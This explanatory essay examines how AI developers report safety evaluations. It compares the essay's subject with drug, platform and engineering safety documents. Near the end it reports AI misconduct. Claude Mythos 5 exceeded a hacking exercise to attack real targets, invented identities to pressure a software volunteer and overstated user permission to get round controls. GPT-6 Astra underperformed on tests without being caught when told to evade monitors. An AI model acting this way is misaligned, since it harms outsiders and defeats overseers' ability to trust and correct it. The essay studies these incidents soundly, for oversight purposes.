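In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published all three reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what they included when they chose the details themselves.

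| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another | 11 of 23 at best | 5 of 19 at best |
| Margin of error on a virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human experts' score on that test | Yes | Yes | No |
| An example question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| What results would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

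The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. For 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, at least one test across all three reports met the criterion partly or fully. As with safety frameworks, a company could have done much better by copying its competitors' best answers.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria, including those in the last three rows of the table. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have withheld example questions and elicitation details for security or commercial reasons, or may not have thought to include them. A template would remind companies to include these details, but it would need something like STREAM's rule on independent bodies to deal with those withheld deliberately.

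In the Gemini report, Google DeepMind compared the model's results on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to be worrying. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

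The number of questions in a test can change how a reader interprets a score. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. If a model scored 70% on it, the 95% margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way, assuming the questions were independent. A reader who knew the number of questions could calculate this margin even if the developer had not reported it.

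Grading involved some judgement. Usually two of the three researchers scored each test separately, then all three met to settle disagreements and asked the companies to comment. But all three had helped write STREAM, and they chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. Some other companies had published too little to compare, or no report at all.

### One virology test with two sets of scores

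The o3 report shows how much a result can depend on a detail of the method. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, with one correct answer per question. The test asks for help with problems in laboratory work. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at this work.

SecureBio later tested o3 and o1 on its recommended version, in which a model must identify every correct answer, and they scored 44% and 35% respectively. Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling that hid o3's improvement.

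The harder version can also make a small improvement look large. Suppose each question has five statements and a model must judge all five correctly. If its judgements are independent, raising its accuracy on individual statements from about 81% to about 85% would raise its test score from 35% to 44%. Readers therefore need to know the scoring method to interpret either result.

STREAM asks developers to report any departure from a test's standard method. This disclosure would help readers of a new report, but it would not have solved the problem in April 2025, because SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out. OpenAI stated that it used the single-answer version but did not explain how that choice might affect the scores. It did explain its changes to another laboratory test, which it had made harder by removing the multiple-choice answers.

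A template could include fields for the likely effect of the chosen format and for a correction if a better method later changes the result. Regulators could collect the correction in the regular updates that the EU code requires.

### Results that do not explain the conclusion

A report can include all the scores without explaining why the developer considers the model safe. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of the same companies' reports, points out that o3 matched or beat human experts on most of its biology tests. OpenAI still concluded that the model lacked dangerous biological capabilities, without explaining why these results did not count against that conclusion. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon, but it did not say what result would have led it to a different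 conclusion.

The last row of the table matters because a company that states in advance which results would worry it can't easily reinterpret them afterwards. OpenAI already had such "indicative thresholds" internally, according to Reed and colleagues, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests. Neither company explained publicly how results from several tests would together lead to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may want to weigh the evidence as a whole, so they ask only for an indicative set of worrying results, which a company could revise later.

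*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different remedy for research papers. Authors would list every safety claim with the evidence needed to check it. If they could not show that evidence to anyone, even confidentially, they could still describe their work but could not use it to claim that a model was safe enough to release. A regulator could apply the same rule to model reports without prescribing their layout.

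### Whether later reports follow STREAM

It is unclear how many developers use STREAM. There does not seem to be a published comparison of 2026 reports against it, and a developer can report the same information without using the checklist.

Two reports from September 2026 do include some of the items in STREAM. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 groups its automated biology tests by threat, and each section states which model version the company tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives margins of error for some tests of resistance to misuse and states whether certain safeguards were on during testing. The virology test is also still in use, as it appears in Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

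Governments are recommending similar contents. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and method, the exact system tested and the sources of uncertainty. Like the medical checklists, this list may have little effect unless someone checks reports against it.

### Comparing documents by machine

Even when two developers include the same information, a reader may struggle to find it because section names vary. For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined documents on five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight.

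A compulsory set of headings would solve this, but software may make one unnecessary. Mamirov and colleagues built a system that searches the web for information on a model and gives the results to three language models. Each rates every item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the system uses the majority rating. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

The scores suggest that safety information is often missing. Deception was worth four points per model, and developers lost 148 of the 200 points available across the 50 models (74%). They lost 62% of the points for hallucinations, where a model makes things up, and 58% for child safety. Some leading companies scored around 80% overall, while most others scored below 60%.

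Mamirov and colleagues don't report checking these scores against human judgements. Their scoring table has 36 items, so scoring 50 models would take 1,800 decisions. If each of the three language models were wrong 10% of the time, and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time, or about 50 times. That would be good enough to spot broad patterns. But all three language models read the same search results, so they would probably all mark an item as absent if the search had missed the right page.

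Human readers can also compare a small number of reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out eight companies' tests side by side. Its table shows that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered biological risks but not chemical ones. The company's September 2026 report has a section of results on both, though the comparison may not have caused the change.

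Software that can easily read documents reduces the need for compulsory headings and a compulsory order, and will reduce it further as language models improve. It reduces the need for fixed questions much less. Software can recognise that "how to use" and "intended applications" mean the same thing, but it can't extract an example question that a developer never published, or put two scores on the same scale if the developers used different versions of a test.

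When a report does not mention a test, software cannot determine whether the developer ran it without reporting it or never ran it. A "not tested" box would help distinguish these cases. A better language model would only detect the omission more reliably.

Machine scoring could also encourage box-ticking. Mamirov and colleagues worry that companies might write for the score, but hope that asking for detail will discourage this. However, a company could use a language model to write pages of detailed text with little meaning, and another language model might give it full marks.

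They recommend a mixed format. Developers would fill in 20 to 30 essential fields in a form that software can read, alongside their existing documents.

### Complete documentation and missing test settings

In *Evaluation Cards*, Anka Reuel, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues applied machine reading on a much larger scale. By June 2026, they had combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 tests. They then checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For most tests, they looked only for the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum output length.

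At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model on the same test. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

A form could probably close much of this gap, because the settings are easy to look up, like the animal housing details in the PLOS ONE trial. Some may already be public in documents that the collection does not include.

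The settings matter because results often disagree. Only 1.8% of model-test pairs had results from more than one party, but of 181 cases where several organisations reported the same measure, 94 had scores that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. On one mathematics test, for instance, GPT-5's score ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether the difference comes from the method or from a mistake. Some of the disagreements may not be real, because the software that matched tests with different names was right only 77% of the time in a sample.

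Reuel and colleagues also used 28 fields to calculate how complete each test's documentation was. The median was only 10.7%, but this reflects gaps in their database as much as the tests themselves. They had detailed records for just 211 of the 635 tests, so the median test had none. Among the tests reported for GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a detailed record and 11% complete for those without.

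They warn that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of good testing, when it measures only how much someone wrote down. To discourage this, they do not give grades or set a pass mark. The record for MMLU-Pro, a widely used test, fills 26 of the 28 fields, so someone who read only that record would think the test's results were much easier to check than they are. Of the 5,079 results reported for it, 98% lack at least one of the settings needed to repeat them.

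The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford University researchers started, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the average score in the 2025 edition was 40 and that transparency had declined since the year before. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for information about the model itself. No developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Such overlap can make a model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned the answers to a safety test without behaving well elsewhere.

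By contrast, xAI was among the companies that scored about 80% in the Atlas. The two projects used different lists of questions, and the Atlas gave almost half of its points for safety evaluations and critical risks. A company can therefore look open or secretive depending on the questions used, as Meta's scores for its safety framework also showed.

These scores don't show how companies fill in their reports. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who run evaluations or use them in policy work. The policy specialists wanted plain summaries because they had little time, and several interviewees wanted more detail on how evaluators had run the tests. But the interviews were mainly about what readers need, so they can't show how often the staff who write model reports investigate a question properly rather than copy last year's answer.

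Workload may be a problem. Reuel and colleagues argue that new forms often duplicate what developers have already written in model cards, and that few people have adopted such forms in the past. They therefore designed their system to fill most fields automatically. This saves time, but authors no longer have to think about those questions themselves, which might have led them to discover a problem. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, recommends measuring both the effort of reporting and how well readers understand the result.

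### Topics that developers added themselves

Free-form reports do best on topics that no checklist had included. Anthropic's September 2026 report has sections on reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task as intended, and on sandbagging, in which it deliberately does badly on a test. It also has about 25 pages on model welfare, which concerns whether the model might have experiences or interests that matter. The 2019 model card did not cover any of these topics.

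While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. An outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low".

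OpenAI similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When instructed to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. A form from a few years earlier would probably have had no field for these specific weaknesses.

Outside testers benefit from open-ended reporting too. SecureBio ran set tests and also had free-form conversations with two pre-release versions of an OpenAI model. The models usually recognised dangerous requests and refused to give detailed help, but SecureBio could weaken the refusals by changing how it wrote the prompts. The first version of STREAM does not cover this kind of testing.

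The companies found these problems by monitoring and testing their models. The free format only gave them room to report the problems publicly. They also had some guidance on what to include, since Anthropic's compliance policy covers California's law and the EU code, both of which list topics to report. A template with a large open section might have worked just as well.

Most developers, like the guarded ones in the earlier example, also made little use of their freedom. They lost most of the Atlas's points for reporting on deception, even though leading companies had already shown how to do it.

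Reports are hard to compare when a topic is new. OpenAI's report has a section on "metagaming", which it defines as a model reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Anthropic's has one on "grader awareness", which seems to cover a similar topic, but figures from the two sections may not measure the same thing. OpenAI renamed and revised its section six days after publication, and removed a chart to reduce confusion. A regulator that had set a standard definition that month might have chosen a bad one.

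Even one company's reports can be hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns readers generally not to compare scores from its earlier reports with those in the latest ones, because its tests and grading methods change. It therefore publishes new scores for a few older models beside those for the new model. A regulator could require companies to do this without choosing the tests itself.

Free-form reports also keep getting longer. Anthropic's is more than 200 pages long, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review by a regular reader of these reports, concentrates on what has changed since the last one. Both companies publish a log of corrections made after release, which helps. OpenAI's log, for example, records a correction to some health scores because the company had set up the tests wrongly. But these logs don't show which risks are new since the previous model.

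Topics can move from free text into a template once several developers have reported them. Mamirov and colleagues based their scoring table partly on existing reports, which is probably why it includes deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It has no item for reward hacking or model welfare, although Anthropic had already written about both in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that relied on the table would have had no prompt to look for reward hacking and would have earned no points for reporting it.

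## What official reviews found in filed plans and safety cases

Inspectors and accident investigators can compare a plan with what later happened, which a checklist score does not do. They have done this for drugs, online platforms, a military aircraft and an oil well, and in 2026 for an AI model.

### Europe's modular drug plans

Since 2005, companies that want to sell a new drug in the EU have generally had to file a risk management plan. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) prescribes the numbered sections and the company writes the text, so the format is mixed. One section lists the drug's important known and suspected risks and any "missing information", such as how it affects pregnant women. Another covers which kinds of patient the trials left out. The company must also explain how it will investigate or reduce each concern.

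The question about untested patients would work well for AI. For the ambulance service's developer, it would become "Which callers did your tests leave out?" An obvious answer would be callers who need an interpreter.

However, a long list of concerns can hide the important ones. In 2017, the EMA revised its guidance so that companies would list only the risks that needed further study or special precautions. Companies have also been slow to resolve the uncertainties listed in their plans. *Risk Management Plans as a Tool for Proactive Pharmacovigilance* (Vermeer et al., 2014) followed newly approved drugs and found that companies had resolved only a minority of them after several years.

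The EMA tried a more uniform approach for the 2009 swine flu vaccines. Its core plan required every manufacturer to watch for the same conditions, including convulsions and Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The plan did not list narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. About 30 million Europeans received one of these vaccines, Pandemrix. In August 2010, authorities in Sweden and Finland announced that they were investigating reports of narcolepsy in vaccinated children and teenagers. A Finnish study by Nohynek and colleagues (2012) later estimated nine cases a year per 100,000 vaccinated people aged 4 to 19, compared with 0.7 among the unvaccinated.

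The fixed list left out narcolepsy, the most important harm. A bespoke plan would probably have left it out too, because hardly anyone had connected it with flu vaccines. Doctors found the problem because they could report any suspected side effect, whether or not it was on a list. European researchers later included narcolepsy in a fixed list of conditions to monitor for the COVID-19 vaccines, which made sure that people looked for it.

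### Individually designed programmes in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a safety programme, known as a REMS, for a drug whose risks might otherwise outweigh its benefits. The company and the FDA design each programme around the drug. Some only provide information to doctors, while others require doctors to be certified or patients to join a register. The company must regularly assess whether its programme is working.

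In 2013, the inspector general of the US health department reviewed 49 of these assessments and found that 23 lacked some of the information the FDA had requested. The FDA's own reviewers had concluded that only seven of the 49 programmes were meeting all their goals. The inspector general also found that the FDA had no reliable method for judging whether the programmes worked, and had no power to punish companies for leaving out requested information.

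The bespoke design explains only part of this. Because each drug had different goals and measures, officials could not easily compare programmes or use one to predict how another would work. But nearly half of the assessments were incomplete even though the FDA had asked each company in writing for specific items. As in the checklist trials, requests for information achieved much less when no one could enforce them.

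Choosing the wrong measure can also make a programme look successful. Rollman and colleagues (2019) used a freedom of information request to obtain assessments of a programme for fast-acting fentanyl products, which can kill patients whose bodies are not used to opioids. In surveys, most prescribers knew that they should not give the drugs to such patients. But insurance records suggested that, depending on the product, about a third to just over half of the patients who received them were not used to opioids.

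A template that asked only about prescribers' knowledge would have let every company report good results while patients remained in danger. A field for the share of patients who received the drug against the rules would have been much more useful. Even so, the FDA already held assessments with insurance figures that revealed the problem, and Rollman and colleagues found that it had made no substantial changes to the programme in response.

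The FDA has since standardised parts of these programmes. It proposed a common layout and standard wording for the main document in 2017 and issued the final guidance in 2023. The main aim was to help doctors and pharmacists, who had to follow many differently organised programmes. In draft guidance from 2024, which is more relevant to finding risks, the FDA asks companies to link each goal to the activities meant to achieve it and the measure that would show success. A company using this approach for fentanyl would have had to explain how a survey of doctors could show that patients were safe.

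It is too early to know whether this has helped. In 2020, the inspector general reviewed the opioid programmes and again found their effectiveness uncertain, but the FDA had not yet finished either change. No later official review seems to compare assessments from before and after the changes.

### Online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year. The law lists what these assessments must cover, including risks such as illegal products and harm to children, and factors that may affect those risks, such as the design of recommendation systems. Platforms choose the structure and measures.

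Most of the large platforms published their first assessments in late 2024. In March 2025, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaign and research organisations, reported that these assessments focused on harmful content from users much more than on dangers from the platforms' own design choices. The platforms also gave few figures that an outsider could use to judge whether their safeguards worked. The coalition's members campaign for stricter regulation, but official investigators have since criticised individual assessments on similar grounds.

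The clearest case is the online marketplace Temu. In preliminary findings from July 2025, the European Commission said Temu's 2024 assessment was inaccurate and relied on general industry information instead of details about Temu's own marketplace. The Commission's mystery shopping also suggested that customers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, including baby toys and small electronics.

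Temu's assessment, as the Commission described it, was close to boilerplate. A template could have required Temu to test a random sample of products and report how many broke the rules, which would have made general information about other companies obviously inadequate. But Temu could still have sampled badly or reported a false figure, and the Commission would have needed its mystery shoppers to find out.

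In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary view, which TikTok can contest, that the company had not adequately assessed how features such as endless scrolling might harm its users' wellbeing. The law already required platforms to consider their design, so naming the topic had not been enough. The Commission pointed to signs of compulsive use that it thought TikTok had disregarded, including how much time children spent on the app at night. A template with fixed fields could require those figures, but officials know to ask for them partly because of this investigation.

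Platforms publish separate transparency reports, in which they count items such as removed posts and complaints received. The Commission adopted compulsory templates for these reports in November 2024. Platforms began collecting data in the new format in July 2025, for publication in early 2026.

An older part of the same law gives some idea of what to expect. It requires platforms to send a record of each decision to remove or restrict content to a public database with fixed fields. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. Many of the records were inconsistent, and X had the most problems. Some fields were also poorly suited to the platforms' work.

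The fixed format made some inaccuracies easy to find, though it did not make the data accurate. A computer can check whether two documents give the same figure for the same thing. Nobody could run that check on Temu's assessment. The database covers only content that platforms have acted on, so even perfectly accurate records would reveal little about a danger that a platform had overlooked.

### A tailored safety case and a copied spill plan

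A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Because engineers write it about one system, it should contain less boilerplate than a standard form. The Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, had a safety case. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died.

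The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot-air pipe because of decades-old design weaknesses. The defence company BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with another company, QinetiQ, as the independent adviser. The safety case rated a fuel leak as improbable in the compartment where the fire probably began, although leaks were common across the fleet.

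Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

The safety case also had some standard fields, including a status for each hazard. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and another 30% were "unclassified". An official could have learned that most of the analysis was incomplete by counting these entries. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems did not make this clear to its customer, and neither the ministry nor QinetiQ examined the work closely enough to notice.

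US rules prescribed the sections of oil spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico, including one on wildlife and other resources that a spill might damage, but companies wrote the contents. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people and starting a huge spill, investigators read BP's plan. It listed seals and walruses among the animals at risk, although neither lives in the Gulf. It also named a wildlife expert who had died several years before BP submitted the plan.

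*Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, said that four other oil companies had filed plans almost identical to BP's, and that three of those also mistakenly mentioned walruses. The claims about equipment probably mattered more than the mistakes about wildlife. In a plan the regulator had approved, BP said it could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day, about eight times the highest official estimate of the flow from the well. After the spill, skimming boats collected only about 3% of the oil.

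Box-ticking therefore occurred in both a tailored document and a copied one. Format had more effect on how easily a reader could have detected it than on whether it occurred. Anyone with a basic knowledge of the Gulf could have seen that the walruses were an error, and phrase-matching software could have found the shared text. The Nimrod's leak rating looked like the judgement of engineers who knew the aircraft, and a reader had to compare it with maintenance records to see that it was wrong. If nobody checks, a poor tailored document may be more dangerous than a poor copied one because it is more convincing.

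Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, proportionate and written largely by people who worked with the equipment. He did not recommend a standard template. He suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of setting out to prove safety. A regulator could make the same change to an AI form by asking "What is most likely to go wrong?" instead of "Why is this system safe?"

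### Claude Mythos 5 and the July 2026 test

The closest AI equivalent of these inquiries concerns Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 alongside Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 and six other models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer in charge, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

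Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the conditions differed from those ordinary users face.

The release documents had described milder versions of much of this conduct.

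| Conduct | Release documents, June 2026 | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Going too far to finish a task | Occasional "reckless or destructive actions", more often than with Claude Opus 4.8 | Unsanctioned actions in 21% of the runs in AISI's exercise |
| Deceiving others | A false claim to a supplier in a simulated business | Invented identities to mislead a real person |
| Explaining away warning signs | Reading instructions as giving more permission than they did | Poor arguments that real people were part of the simulation |
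| Overall risk from misaligned behaviour | "Very low" | "Low" |

A careful reader of the system card would have known that Mythos 5 sometimes overstepped its instructions. Anthropic called the model's tendency to take destructive actions in one test an apparent "regression" from earlier models. But the card also reported that monitoring had found no openly malicious actions or long-running deception. The launch announcement was even more reassuring, describing the level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". Neither document gave readers reason to expect a sustained attempt to deceive a stranger.

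Anthropic does not seem to have knowingly left out behaviour this serious. In September, it published an assessment of four other incidents, one involving Mythos 5, in which its models had gained access to real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. AISI had also tested Mythos 5 for misalignment before release, but only for sabotage of safety research, a limit that AISI stated in the system card.

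Anthropic asked another of its models to compare a draft of the alignment section of its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with the company's internal discussions. The model replied that the draft included every substantive concern it had found in those discussions, but this check could not find a danger that nobody had discussed. Outside reviews that concentrate on reporting have the same limitation. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card with four earlier ones to assess its transparency and verifiability, and was not intended to evaluate the models themselves.

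### Whether a fixed field would have helped

Someone would have had to foresee this exact behaviour to include a field for it, and neither Anthropic nor AISI did. If asked more generally what it had not tested, the company might have given a long list that omitted this behaviour, because a company can only list the gaps it knows about.

A question about the tests themselves looks more promising, for example "Did any test reach real outside systems, and how did you check?" Answering it would not have required anyone to predict what Mythos 5 would do. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 test records, and disclosed them on 30 July. All four occurred during its regular pre-release exercises. If the Mythos 5 incident took place before the model's release on 9 June, the evidence was already in the company's files when it published the system card. Having to answer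 the question might then have led Anthropic to search earlier. But Anthropic might also have quickly and sincerely answered "no", and even the July search missed the fourth incident.

A common unit would have made the existing warnings easier to interpret. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the company monitored internally, but a model working on a long task may produce thousands of responses. If each response had an independent 0.01% chance of such behaviour, about 18% of tasks with 2,000 responses would include at least one case. The real figure could be much lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit, and most of these cases were far milder than what happened in July. A template could require a rate per task, which readers need in order to judge what may go wrong in a day-long task.

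The overall rating has a similar problem, because neither "low" nor "very low" has a number or definition. For 16 days, the summary of the June card gave the risk as "low" by mistake, before Anthropic corrected it to "very low". Anthropic later raised the rating to "low" deliberately, and explained in the card for the next model that the incidents had made the company less certain, but readers can't tell how large that change was.

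A model report with a field for how the model answers questions about harm could have shown an excellent result that was accurate but misleading. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person outside the exercise. When they questioned Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they let it continue the task with all 16 pieces in place, it attacked in every run they observed. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

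A clearer warning might not have changed the July test either. AISI's staff had contributed to the system card, which was public weeks before the exercise began. They had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and say they did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. They had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because the need for such an instruction had not been clear. A field stating what testers should do differently with this model might have prompted them to reconsider, but the published documents don't show whether it would have.

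Both organisations were examining an incident they had played a part in, but they published separate accounts and have involved METR as an independent reviewer. They also agree that documents and good behaviour are not enough. AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, and AISI checked for it in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it occurred more often than with earlier OpenAI models. A template could now include a field for this result, much as narcolepsy was added to the list for vaccines. The result would need careful interpretation, though, because a future model could score well simply by recognising that it is in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of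 their reconstruction of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often.

### Why inquiries can't settle the question

Investigators usually study failures, which makes it hard to compare formats. Suppose 900 companies file tailored plans, 100 use a template, and 1% of each group has a serious accident. Inquiries would examine nine tailored plans and one templated plan, so a reader might conclude that tailored plans were more dangerous even though the accident rates were the same. Comparing the rates requires counting the plans that never led to an inquiry as well.

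Safety documents that prevent accidents leave much less evidence than those that fail. If a safety case had led an engineer to replace the Nimrod's hot-air pipe in 2004, there would have been no fire, no review and probably no public record that the document had saved 14 lives. Investigators also have the advantage of knowing which of hundreds of hazards turned out to matter. A rating that looks absurd after an accident may have been an understandable mistake when the plan was written, although that excuse is weak for a plan that listed walruses in the Gulf of Mexico.

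The American review of drug programmes is better evidence in this respect, because the inspector general did not choose what to examine in response to a disaster. The study of the platforms' database covered every record from the eight companies for 100 days. But neither compared two formats for the same risk. Regulators could make that comparison by choosing AI systems at random, including ones with no known problems, and sending inspectors to test them. If some developers had used a template and others had written freely, the regulator could count, for each group, the problems that inspectors found but that were missing from the documents.
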